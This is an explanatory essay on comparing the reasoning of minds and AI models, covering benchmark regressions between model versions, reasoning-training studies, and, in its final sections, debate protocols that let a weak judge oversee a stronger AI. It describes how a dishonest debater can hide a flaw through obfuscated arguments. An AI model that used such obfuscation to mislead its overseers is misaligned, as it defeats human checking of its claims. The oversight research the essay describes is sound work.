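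A commenter on Arbital's page takes "efficient relative to someone" to mean "smarter in every way" than that person, and points out that a system can be useful or dangerous long before it reaches that level.

### Better for every decision

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell compared sources of information by their usefulness. A source, which he called an experiment, gives signals whose probabilities depend on the true state of the world. One source dominates another if every Bayesian decision maker can do at least as well with it, whatever their possible actions, payoffs and initial beliefs (Tamuz 2026, *The Value and Cost of Information*; QuantEcon, *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*).

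Blackwell proved that one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision exactly when adding random noise to the first source's signals can produce the second's. For example, suppose one medical test is right 90 percent of the time and another 70 percent, for sick and healthy people alike. If we report the opposite of the better test's result in a randomly chosen quarter of cases, the report is right 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70 percent of the time. A doctor who has the better test can therefore always imitate the worse one, so the better test is at least as good for every decision.

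Many pairs of sources are incomparable. Rosa's source is better for a bet on whether the die shows an even number, and Lena's is better for a bet on whether it shows more than 3. In a less obvious case from Tamuz, a yes-or-no test that is right 99 percent of the time doesn't dominate even a very noisy measurement whose errors follow a bell curve. If you start from even odds, the test can never make you more than 99 percent sure, but the measurement occasionally gives a reading extreme enough to make you surer than that. Someone who should act only when 99.9 percent sure would prefer the measurement.

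Some of these pairs become comparable when each source is used repeatedly. Tamuz reports that two sources can be incomparable when each is used once, even though two independent signals from one dominate two from the other. With many signals, the chance of a wrong decision usually falls exponentially, at a rate that depends on the source and not on the decision. For any problem with finitely many options, the source with the faster rate is eventually better, though the number of signals needed depends on the problem.

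The pool of two sound provers is the lowest prover that ranks at least as high as both. Under Blackwell's ordering, however, two sources may have no least informative source above them both, and no most informative source below them both, as Bertschinger and Rauh (2014) prove in *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice*.

Blackwell's ordering depends less on the judge than domination does, because people with different initial beliefs will agree on the ranking if they agree about how the sources work. But it ranks only sources, and assumes that whoever receives the signals uses them perfectly, so a brilliant statistician and a beginner with the same data tie. If we treat a mind's stated opinions as a source, the inverted expert ranks as high as an expert who is always right, because anyone who knows about the inversion can find the prize.

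### Letting someone else decide

We can exclude the inverted expert by asking whether you would let the expert make your decisions, using the expert's own probabilities. Dorst and colleagues say that you "value" an expert if, for every decision problem, you expect to do at least as well by letting the expert decide as by deciding for yourself. You have to choose whether to defer before hearing what the expert thinks. You wouldn't let the inverted expert choose a box, because you know the expert would choose the wrong one.

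They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call total trust. You totally trust an expert if, for every quantity X and every number t,

E[X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t] ≥ t

where E is your own expectation. In other words, when you learn that the expert's estimate is high, yours becomes high as well. The trusted party is therefore the better informed of the two, whereas in Alexander's total endorsement the agent that does the endorsing has the higher level.

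Total trust doesn't require you to agree exactly with the expert. Suppose a ball is either red or blue, and you think each colour equally likely. You know that the expert is 90 percent sure of red if the ball is red, and 80 percent sure of blue if it is blue. If you hear that the expert is 90 percent sure of red, you become certain that the ball is red. Dorst and colleagues call such experts modest, because they aren't sure what their own opinions are. An expert who noticed being 90 percent sure of red, and knew that this happens only when the ball is red, would be certain too.

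This expert is closer to the truth than you are whichever colour the ball is, so you should let the expert decide. But the expert doesn't dominate someone who always says 50 percent, because when you hear the expert give red a probability of 90 percent, your own probability for red becomes 100 percent. Domination can therefore fail to rank a mind above one that is less accurate in every possible case, which counts against using it as a general test of who is better informed.

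The same gap can appear with experts who know their own opinions, if you trust them only on certain subjects. *Local Trust*, a post based on work by Dorst and colleagues, describes a forecaster who is accurate when she gives a 100, 25 or 0 percent chance of rain. When she says 75 percent, it rains only 70 percent of the time. You would do better to let her decide any bet on rain than to decide it yourself using a fixed probability of 40 percent. You would do better still to hear her forecast and correct 75 percent to 70, so someone who knows less than an expert can sometimes improve on the expert's opinion.

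You can trust an expert on every yes-or-no question and still expect to lose by letting the expert choose your bets. Dorst and colleagues give an example with three possible states of the world in which you trust an expert about the probability of every statement, even given any other statement. A bet pays 29, −3 or −13 depending on the state. You expect to lose 0.26 by taking it, but you know that the expert will take it whatever the expert's exact opinions are. Total trust rules this out because it applies to quantities, such as the payoff of a bet, as well as to statements.

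Dorst and colleagues also show that a version of the original idea about accuracy holds. You totally trust an expert exactly when you expect the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as yours on every question, by every reasonable measure. A measure is reasonable if nobody expects somebody else's known estimate to score better than their own. Before the roll, for example, Tom's probability for 6 has an expected squared error of about 0.14, and Rosa's about 0.11. So Tom can expect Rosa to be more accurate about 6, even though she isn't when the die lands on 2.

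A single measure of accuracy, such as squared error, wouldn't be enough to show that one mind is better informed than another. You can expect an expert to do better than you by that measure on every question and still have good reason not to let the expert decide for you.

### Which relations imply which

The table applies each relation to the examples above. Total trust and the stronger sense of efficiency are relative to an observer who knows how everyone gets their information but has no evidence about the answer. In the third row, the doctors use the two medical tests, whose errors are independent.

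| Mind | Compared with | Dominates? | At least as good a source (Blackwell)? | Efficient? | Totally trusted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | Tom | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Rosa | Lena | no | no | yes | yes |
| Doctor with the 90% test | Doctor with the 70% test | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Overconfident forecaster (rain only) | Someone who always says 40% | no | yes | no | yes |
| Inverted expert | Someone who always says 50% | no | yes | no | no |

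With finitely many possibilities, domination implies the other three relations. If the judge agrees with the first mind whatever she learns about the two sets of beliefs, she agrees with it when she learns only its estimate, so the first mind is efficient relative to her. Once she knows the first mind's beliefs, she learns nothing more from the second's, so she could imitate the second mind's beliefs by adding noise to the first's, which is Blackwell's condition.

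Efficiency implies total trust. If you would adopt whatever estimate the expert gave, then on learning only that her estimate is at least t, you average over numbers that are all at least t, so your own estimate is also at least t. The converse is false, since you trust the forecaster about rain but can predict that her forecast of 75 percent is too high.

Blackwell's ordering doesn't imply any of the others. It doesn't imply domination, for example, because domination requires that the lower-ranked mind have nothing to add. Suppose a patient is equally likely to be sick or healthy, and the 90 percent test comes back positive while the 70 percent test comes back negative. A judge who knows both results will put the chance of sickness at about 79 percent, not the 90 percent that the better test alone would give. The doctor with the better test is the one to consult if you can consult only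 one, but the other doctor still has something to add.

None of the four relations ranks every pair of minds. Domination and Blackwell's ordering leave Rosa and Lena unranked, and so do efficiency and total trust if each judges the other. Rosa knows that the number is even, so she can tell that Lena's probability for "even" is too low, and Lena can likewise tell that Rosa's probability for "above 3" is too low.

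## Whether AI models can be placed in a single order

Developers usually compare AI models by their average scores on benchmarks. Averages always produce a single order, but that order may not match the inferential ordering. Suppose an old model solves 80 of 100 problems and a new one solves 90. If the old model solves all ten problems that the new one misses, then the new model has gained 20 problems and lost 10, and the two are incomparable. With the same scores, the new model could instead have gained 10 problems and lost none, which would put it strictly above the old one on these problems.

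The uncertainty shrinks as scores approach 100 percent. If the old model solves 50 of 100 problems and the new one solves 55, the new one could fail as many as 45 that the old one solved. If the new one solves all 100, it solves every problem the old one did.

Average scores can show that a new model does not rank at least as high as an old one. If the old model scores higher on even one benchmark, it must solve at least one problem there that the new model misses. Showing that the new model does rank at least as high requires comparing the two models' answers problem by problem.

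### What new versions lose

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) makes this comparison for five updates of small models whose weights anyone can download. Each version answered each problem once, and Sheng and Lu counted the problems that the old version got right and the new version got wrong. The table gives the lowest and highest figures among the five updates.

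| Benchmark | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Old version's correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice, many subjects) | −0.6 to +14.2 | 24.7% to 29.3% |
| GPQA (multiple choice, advanced science) | +1.1 to +7.6 | 29.4% to 47.2% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | +3.1 to +35.6 | 2.6% to 23.6% |
| MATH (competition maths) | +1.8 to +32.0 | 5.2% to 55.2% |
| HumanEval (programming) | +1.2 to +18.3 | 10.4% to 25.4% |
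| MBPP (programming) | +2.2 to +15.0 | 10.1% to 14.0% |

Every update lost some correct answers on every benchmark. The smallest loss was from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 on school maths, where the new version missed 31 of the 1,196 problems that the old one had solved. The largest was in a Mistral update, which lost 248 of 449 correct answers on competition maths even though its overall accuracy rose. Some losses were on easy questions. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen 2.5 gave the expected answer, the blue whale, but Qwen 3 answered the howler monkey.

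Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options. Suppose Qwen 2.5 knew the answers to 35 percent of them and guessed at random on the rest. It would get another 6.5 percent right by luck, which would give its actual score of 41.5 percent. If Qwen 3 knew the same answers and made fresh guesses, it would lose about 14 percent of Qwen 2.5's correct answers. It lost 29 percent, so guessing of this kind could explain about half of the loss. Guessing matters more on GPQA, where accuracy was close to chance. It matters much less in programming, where a program has to pass a set of tests, but the programming percentages are imprecise because each update lost only 10 to 40 answers.

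One answer is also weak evidence of how reliably a model solves a problem. Suppose the old version solves a problem in half its attempts and the new version in 70 percent. The new version is better, but if each makes one independent attempt, there is a 15 percent chance that only the old one succeeds.

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 the same 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each. Average accuracy rose from 44.9 percent for Qwen 2.5 to 47.7 percent for Qwen 3. Qwen 3 did better on 15.3 percent of the questions and worse on 12.7 percent, counting only changes too large to be explained by ordinary variation between attempts.

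Cacioli also reports that randomly swapping the labels "old" and "new" could produce this many losses. That doesn't show the losses are noise, because swapping the labels turns a large gain into an equally large loss. Among the Qwen questions that changed, the median change was nine answers out of ten. If a model's chance of answering correctly had stayed the same, its score on a question would fall by nine or more at most about once in 50,000 questions. Many of the changes must therefore be real.

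Comparing single answers is an unreliable way to detect such changes. For the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, Cacioli found that comparing one answer from each version missed 42 percent of the questions on which performance had really changed, and that a quarter of the changes it did find were within normal variation. Sheng and Lu's figures may therefore be too high for some updates and too low for others.

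Ten correct answers out of ten don't prove that a model can infer the answer, because it may consistently choose the right option for a bad reason. Similarly, a sign that always reads "no" gives the correct answer to "Is it raining?" every time if somebody puts it up only in dry weather.

If each version solves problems that the other misses, one might try to use both. Sheng and Lu tested this by giving the old version the 10 percent of problems that the new version seemed most likely to have got wrong. In the best of three cases, this recovered 29 percent of the lost answers and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In the other two, it brought no overall gain, because the old version got some problems wrong that the new one would have solved. Sheng and Lu chose the signals for flagging likely errors after seeing the results, so even the gain in the best case may be overstated. One of two models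 may have the right answer without anyone knowing which, and the same difficulty arises in choosing between Zoe's and Sam's guesses.

### Losses in commercial models

Those studies used models far weaker than the best current ones. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) included newer commercial models, including some that Google released between May and September 2026. Each model read a search query and a passage and rated the passage's relevance from 0 to 3. A rating counted as correct if it matched a human's. The table gives results for two collections of passages, with a short prompt that asked directly for a rating.

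| Update | Accuracy, first collection | Accuracy, second collection | Correct ratings lost, as a share of all ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 45.0% to 46.7% | 51.6% to 51.2% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite | 46.8% to 54.1% | 58.8% to 62.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | 23.0% to 35.9% | 23.8% to 40.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 55.8% to 35.6% | 60.3% to 38.7% | 28.0% |

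Yu and colleagues wrongly describe at least some of the losses as shares of the old model's correct ratings. GPT-4o Mini was correct about 58 percent of the time, so losing 28 percent of its correct ratings would lower accuracy by only about 16 points, but accuracy fell by more than 20 points. The actual shares lost are about 5 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash and roughly half for GPT-5 Mini.

The Llama update shows how an average can hide losses. The new version corrected 21.8 percent of all the ratings but got wrong another 6.7 percent that the old version had got right. The accuracy figures show only the net gain of about 15 points.

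These results are weaker evidence about inference than lost maths answers are, because relevance is partly a matter of opinion. GPT-5 Mini may be a stricter judge than the people who supplied the ratings. Its loss of accuracy also depended on the prompt. With a longer prompt that asked the models to check whether each passage answered a list of questions, the same update raised accuracy on both collections.

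Yu and colleagues ran the Gemini Flash models three times on one collection to check that their results were stable, and accuracy hardly changed. But accuracy is an average, so it could stay the same even if many individual ratings changed. Repeating Cacioli's analysis with these models would be more informative.

None of the updates described here kept all the old version's correct answers. Requiring a new model to keep only, say, 95 percent of them would make the ordering non-transitive, as a fixed margin for reliability does, because losses can add up over successive updates. A better solution is to report the share that each new model keeps, and rank it at least as high as the old one only when that share is 100 percent.

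### Does reasoning training add new inferences?

The closest thing to a direct test of the inferential ordering compares models before and after they learn to reason. Developers start with a base model, which has learned to continue text. They then use a form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and they adjust it to make the successful attempts more likely. The trained model gets more problems right, but it might only have become more reliable at problems the base model could already solve sometimes.

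*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, to tell these possibilities apart. If a model solves a problem in 1 percent of independent attempts, its pass@1 is 1 percent, but its pass@256 is 92 percent. A large k therefore reveals problems that the model can solve only rarely.

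The researchers tested models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Each base model and its trained version got the same prompt, without worked examples. With one attempt, the trained models did much better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models usually caught up and overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, for example, the largest base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

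Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves and tested it at several stages of this training on mathematics problems that the training hadn't included.

| Training steps | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Suppose, for example, that a base model solves each of ten problems in 5 percent of its attempts. After training, it solves seven of them in 90 percent of its attempts and never solves the other three. Its pass@1 has risen from 5 to 63 percent, but its pass@256 has fallen from almost 100 to 70 percent.

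These are still averages, but Yue and colleagues also list which problems some of the models solved. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23. With this many attempts, the base model therefore ranks strictly above the trained one on this test. On a stretch of about 50 programming problems, both models solved 19, the base model alone solved 4 more, and the trained model alone solved 1, so the two are incomparable on those problems.

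The ranking can therefore depend on the number of attempts, just as the ranking of two methods can depend on how many steps each is allowed. The trained model is the better choice for someone who wants one reliable answer, but the base model might be better for someone who can check hundreds of answers automatically.

### Lucky guesses

With enough attempts, a model can get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64 percent chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. On average, it would get about 19 of the 30 problems right this way, as many as the trained model did.

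Yue and colleagues recognized this issue and checked some of the reasoning by hand. They looked at problems that a model had solved, but in fewer than 5 percent of its attempts. On GSM8K, each model had 25 such problems. The base model gave at least one correct answer with valid reasoning on 24 of its 25, and the trained model did so on 23 of its 25.

For AIME, the researchers removed problems that the base model could occasionally answer without writing out any reasoning, since those seemed easy to guess, which left 18. The base model had solved seven of these in fewer than 5 percent of its attempts. At least one of its solutions was valid for five of the seven, and one other case was unclear. The trained model had solved six such problems, with at least one valid solution for four. Luck therefore explains some of the successes on hard problems but apparently not most, though there are too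 few AIME problems to tell how much luck matters.

One of the base model's solutions, presented as correct, illustrates the difficulty. The problem asks how many people in a town own all four of certain things. The model chooses a valid formula, but adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 when the sum is 2,024. It then gets 805 for a total that should be 905. The two mistakes cancel out, so it reaches the correct answer, 73. This answer shouldn't count under the standard of soundness that the ordering requires, even though the method was right.

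Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming. A program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck, so guessing can't be the whole explanation.

Pass@k also gives a model credit for a right answer even if neither the model nor its user can tell which answer is right. A base model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts also gives 255 wrong answers. This is useful if a program can check them all, but without such a check it is a poor kind of inference. Yue and colleagues point out that choosing words at random would also produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts, which is how the patient clerk finds proofs. They reply that their base models succeed within about a thousand attempts, which is feasible. This answers the comparison with random text, but it doesn't help the user recognize the right answer.

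### Can training go beyond the base model?

Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning leaves a model's reasoning within the limits of its base model. They support this with a test on only two problems, in which the base model gave high probability to the trained model's answers. This suggests that the base model could have produced those answers itself.

Their own figures also include exceptions. They trained the same base model with six different methods. Within 256 attempts, the base model solved 96.2 percent of the MATH500 benchmark, and the six trained versions solved between 96.4 and 97.4 percent. On the unseen problems from their main benchmark, three of the six did slightly better than the base model. These differences are tiny, but they don't fit the claim that base models always do better when they have enough attempts.

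More or different training may also change the result. When Yue and colleagues raised the number of attempts the model made at each problem during training from 8 to 32, its results improved slightly when tested with many attempts, but the base model still overtook it. They leave open whether much longer training would make a difference. *ProRL* (2025) claims that prolonged training can take a model beyond its base. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for curriculum training, which usually moves from easier problems to harder ones.

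If a trained model solves even one problem that its base model can't, the base model doesn't rank at least as high. But training may also have left the model unable to solve some problems that the base model can, in which case the two are incomparable. To show that training produced a strictly better reasoner, researchers would have to show that the trained model solves a new problem and can still solve every problem the base model can.

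Distillation, in which a model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one, seems to extend what a model can do more clearly. Yue and colleagues found that a distilled model solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts they tried. We would expect this if the distilled model had learned inferences from the stronger one, but the results are averages, so it may still fail on some problems that the base model can solve.

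### The case against a single scale

These results concern closely related models, such as two versions of one model. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue more generally that we can't place all intelligent beings on one scale. They reject the view that AI progresses from narrow systems, which do one thing well, to human-level intelligence and then to superintelligence.

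Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are very many possible goals and environments, and a being can be good at some and hopeless at others. For example, a chess program and a self-driving car can't do each other's tasks. To give each being a single score, we would have to divide everything it might do into types and decide how much each type matters. They conclude that any single scale is arbitrary, because about equally plausible ways of doing this would give the same system very different scores.

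Chilson and Schwitzgebel also object to using humans as the standard. We don't usually count it against our general intelligence that we can't calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads or detect electric fields in water, but we tend to count it against AI systems when they fail at things we find easy. They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI combines strengths and weaknesses in ways we aren't used to. For example, an image classifier might mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, which no person would do. In their view, this error shows that the classifier has a blind spot, as people do with optical illusions, rather than little intelligence. For the same reason, they deny that a high score on an IQ test shows that an AI system has broad abilities.

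The argument is strong against the view that there is one correct score. It applies only partly to the inferential ordering, which doesn't need weights. We still have to choose which tasks to include.

The argument also doesn't show how often the choice of weights changes the ranking. If systems that are better at one task are nearly always better at the others, most reasonable schemes will rank them in the same order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept something like this when they say that a single scale loses a lot of information to the extent that different abilities are weakly correlated. How strongly they are correlated is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a group of similar AI models and a group made up of people, bats and chess programs.

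### How much one factor can explain

The main evidence for a single order is that AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, uses this pattern in its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. One underlying factor seems to explain much of the variation in benchmark scores.

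To see what a single factor would imply, consider a standard formula from educational testing. It gives the probability that a model with ability c solves a problem of difficulty d:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

The positive number s measures how sharply the problem separates strong models from weak ones. If ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50 percent. If s is 1 and ability is one unit above difficulty, the probability is 73 percent.

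If this formula were exactly right, a model with greater ability would be more likely to solve any given problem, whatever the values of s and d. By any fixed standard of reliability, it would then solve everything that a weaker model solved. The inferential ordering would therefore be total for these models and problems, and an index that estimated ability accurately would match it.

We can test whether models fit a single order by looking for updates that make a model better in some subjects and worse in others. Cacioli found that Llama 3.1 did better than Llama 3 in economics, law and psychology but worse in physics. Qwen 3 did worse than its predecessor in law but better in the other three subjects. Random variation between attempts could produce a few such reversals on individual questions, but chance would not easily explain the differences between subjects. One factor is therefore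 not enough to describe these updates.

It can still explain almost all the variation among a large group of models. Suppose four models take two benchmarks, with these results:

| Model | First benchmark | Second benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 |
| B | 50 | 50 |
| C | 80 | 84 |
| D | 84 | 80 |

The average of each model's two scores accounts for 99.7 percent of the variation in the table, because the biggest differences are between weak and strong models. But C and D have the same average, and neither is better on both benchmarks. A single factor can easily separate a new model from one released several years earlier but fail to rank the two best models.

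Results from September 2026 suggest that two leading models can each solve problems the other cannot. In a table that OpenAI published, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2 percent, with both models able to use tools. On at least 7.8 percent of all the questions, therefore, Fable was right and Astra was wrong. But when Epoch AI ran both models with a fixed budget on 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, Astra solved two and Fable solved none.

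If both results are reliable, the two models are incomparable. But the exam result may depend on the tools each model had, and the Erdős result could easily be luck. If each of the two solutions was equally likely to come from either model, both would come from Astra a quarter of the time. Still, a model can't solve an unsolved problem by guessing among ten options, and it couldn't have learned the solution from published work if the problem was really unsolved.

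The strong correlation between benchmarks may also reflect how companies develop AI more than it reflects intelligence in general. Developers make their models larger, train them on more data and work on many of the same benchmarks, so it isn't surprising that scores rise together. A single factor that describes these models well might not be suitable for comparing an AI model with a person.

### Ability profiles

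An ability profile gives a model a separate score for each of several abilities, so it is more detailed than a single score but less detailed than a complete list of solved problems. Suppose we rate models' abilities and problems' demands from 0 to 5 in algebra and reading, and a model solves exactly the problems whose demands it meets. A model with 4 in algebra and 3 in reading then solves everything that a model with 3 and 2 solves. It is incomparable with a model that has 3 in algebra and 4 in reading, because each can solve problems that are too hard for the other.

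Profiles can predict inclusion on new problems, which a list of past results can't do. They also show why a model fails, if the ratings are accurate. But somebody has to decide which abilities to include, and that choice affects how many models we can rank. Suppose two models are equally strong overall and each ability is equally likely to favour either one, independently of the others. With two abilities, there is an even chance that one model is ahead on both. With ten, the chance that one is ahead on all ten is 1 in 512.

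Real abilities are not independent, so the true chance is higher. If all ten rose and fell together, one model would always be ahead on everything. The correlations that make a single index work therefore make it easier to rank models by their profiles too. There is no uniquely correct list of abilities, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel say, but a list based on what somebody wants a model to do can still give a useful partial order.

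### The same model in two setups

Even a complete profile describes a model only in a particular setup. In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles, a program called a harness shows the model each puzzle, passes on its moves and may help it keep track of what has happened. In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reported two results for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. Astra scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that used features OpenAI designed to manage the model's working context.

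Barack and Jaegle (2022) give a general argument for expecting such differences in *Extended Intelligence*. They define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, and argue that it belongs to an agent together with its context. They compare this to an electric circuit. A battery, a wire and a socket can light a bulb together but not alone, so the power to light bulbs belongs to the whole system. Similarly, it may be a mistake to ask how well Astra does on ARC-AGI-3 without saying which harness it uses.

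They also conclude that we can't measure different agents' intelligence on a single scale. Some comparisons are still possible, even though context matters. As with people and their tools, we can rank models together with their harnesses, or compare two models in the same harness. If one model solves everything the other does in every harness that anyone would use, we can reasonably say that the model itself ranks at least as high.

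ARC Prize compares models by their results with its standard harness. This is sensible, since otherwise a model could move up the ranking because its developer wrote better software for this benchmark. But a common harness may still suit some models more than others. For someone choosing a system, the result with the best available harness matters more.

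## What a weaker reasoner can know about a stronger one

Most AI benchmarks come with an answer key, so graders needn't be as good at the problems as the models are. But if A ranks strictly above B, A can make some inferences that B can't, and B may have no answer key for those. B could be a person deciding whether to act on an AI model's advice, or a small model checking a larger one's work.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

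If you could predict every move that Deep Blue, IBM's chess program of the 1990s, would make in any position, you could play as well as it did by making those moves. So if you play worse than Deep Blue, you can't predict all its moves, but you can still predict that it will beat you. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names this combination after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who described the difficulty of writing characters more intelligent than their author.

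Your beliefs about who will win don't follow from your beliefs about which moves Deep Blue will make. Arbital shows this with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. In each position, you give a probability for each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using your probabilities. If there are 20 legal moves and you have no idea which is best, you give each 5 percent.

You then have the same expectations about each player's next move, but you expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If half the legal moves in every position are serious mistakes, RandomBlue has about one chance in a million of avoiding them for 20 moves. If Deep Blue makes a move that surprises you, it has probably seen something you missed, whereas a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

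The argument that you can't predict a better player has several limits. It applies only to a player's moves as a whole, since even a beginner can predict some of them. It fails in simple games like noughts and crosses, where many people already play perfectly, so nobody can play better than they do. It also assumes that you can act on your predictions, but a football fan may know exactly where a striker will put a penalty without being able to put it there.

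Similarly, if B has to prove its conclusions, it may be able to predict a stronger A's conclusions without reaching them itself. For example, a prover limited to PA can list theorems of PA + Con(PA) that it can't prove. But in Wolpert's model, where a right answer is enough, B can't strongly infer an A that ranks strictly above it, because if it could, it could also answer everything A can.

Being unpredictable doesn't make a player good, as RandomBlue shows. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* adds that an AI system might surprise people by searching options they find hard to think about, yet still be less competent than they are.

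To predict the outcome, you have to know what the stronger player is trying to achieve, and skill has to make a difference, which it doesn't when calling coin tosses. AI Impacts notes that no intelligence can reliably predict exactly what will happen in chaotic systems, where tiny uncertainties grow quickly. A brilliant forecaster therefore has little advantage over an ordinary one at predicting whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next year.

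You can predict much less about a stronger reasoner if you don't know its goal. Arbital suggests that someone who found a well-designed alien machine could guess that its superconducting cables carried electricity without knowing what the machine was for. They couldn't tell from that whether the machine was safe to switch on.

### Checking an answer you couldn't find

If B judged that A's beliefs epistemically dominated its own, B could adopt them. If B doesn't trust A in this way, A may still be able to give an answer that B can check.

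If you look for the factors of 8,633 by dividing by each prime number in turn, you will need 24 divisions to find that it is 89 × 97. Somebody who is told the answer can check it with one multiplication.

The difference grows quickly with the size of the number. Checking a product of two 100-digit primes by the school method takes about 10,000 one-digit multiplications, plus additions. Finding the primes by trying each possibility would take more than 10^96 divisions. Faster methods exist, but nobody knows one for ordinary computers that stays practical as the numbers grow.

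When A tells B the factors, B gets a new premise, so checking them doesn't raise B's rank. B still can't find the factors from the product alone in a realistic amount of time, but after checking them, B knows them as securely as A does.

B may not recognize every solution, though. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* gives the example of someone in the 11th century looking at the blueprint for a modern air conditioner. They wouldn't know the physics it relies on, so they couldn't tell from the drawing that it would cool a room.

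Questioning A can sometimes help when inspecting its answer doesn't. Suppose Colin can't tell red from green and has two balls that look identical to him. Dana says one is red and the other green. Colin holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them to Dana and asks whether he did. If the balls differ in color, she can always tell. If they don't, she can only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

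Computer scientists call an exchange like this an interactive proof. By the end, Colin is almost certain that Dana can see a difference between the balls, though he never sees it himself.

### How debate helps a limited judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed using debates between two AI systems to help people judge claims they couldn't check alone. One system defends an answer and the other looks for mistakes in it.

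Suppose the first system says it has added up a list of a million numbers. The judge doesn't have time to repeat the sum, but the debate can go as follows:

1. The first system states the total for each half of the list. The judge checks that the two totals add up to the claimed answer.
2. If the answer is wrong, at least one of the two totals must be wrong too. The second system picks one that it says is wrong.
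3. They repeat this with the chosen half. After 20 rounds only one number is left, and the judge looks it up.

The judge does 20 additions instead of a million. Irving and colleagues proved that debate can let a limited judge reach correct verdicts on problems far harder than the judge could solve alone, but their proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. The second system has to know which half of the list contains the mistake, and in harder problems it may be unable to locate the mistake.

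*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a number that is the product of two huge primes. A dishonest debater says that the number is prime, divides the range of possible smaller factors into ten intervals, and claims of each interval that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. Both debaters can find out that the number isn't prime, because a quick test shows this without revealing the factors. But neither can tell which interval contains the smaller factor, so the honest debater can't point to the false claim.

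This is called the obfuscated arguments problem. It isn't only theoretical, since it also arose in earlier experiments with debate.

### Betting on where the flaw is

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose new rules under which the second debater doesn't have to find the flaw. They call the first debater the prover and the second the estimator:

1. The prover splits its claim into a few smaller ones.
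2. The estimator says how likely the smaller claims are to be true.
3. The prover picks one of them and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

The prover gains points when the estimator's probability is wrong in the direction the prover named, and loses points when it is wrong in the other direction. The person's verdict determines the error in the last round, and the estimator's probabilities for the next set of claims determine it in earlier rounds.

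In the example with ten intervals, the estimator can say that each claim is 90 percent likely to be true and that exactly one is false. The prover doesn't know which one either, so it can only choose at random. If it says that 90 percent is too low, it has a 90 percent chance of gaining 0.1 points and a 10 percent chance of losing 0.9, which averages to zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero. The estimator can still reject the claim that the number is prime, because it is sure that one of the ten smaller claims is false.

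Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can always do about this well on average, using computing power comparable to the prover's. The computing power needed rises roughly eightfold with each extra claim per round, so the prover can split its argument into only a few claims at a time. The person judging the debate can be much weaker than the prover, but needs help from a second system about as strong as the prover.

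An honest prover can also win if it can answer all the smaller claims and its argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if its conclusion has at most a ρε probability of being wrong whenever each smaller claim has at most an ε probability. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that a majority do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove that majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion requires ten claims to all be true, ρ is 10.

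The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the prover splits the argument. With three splits, this minimum is 1/256 if ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 if ρ is 10. The smaller this minimum, the more computation the estimator needs to keep a dishonest prover's payoff below it.

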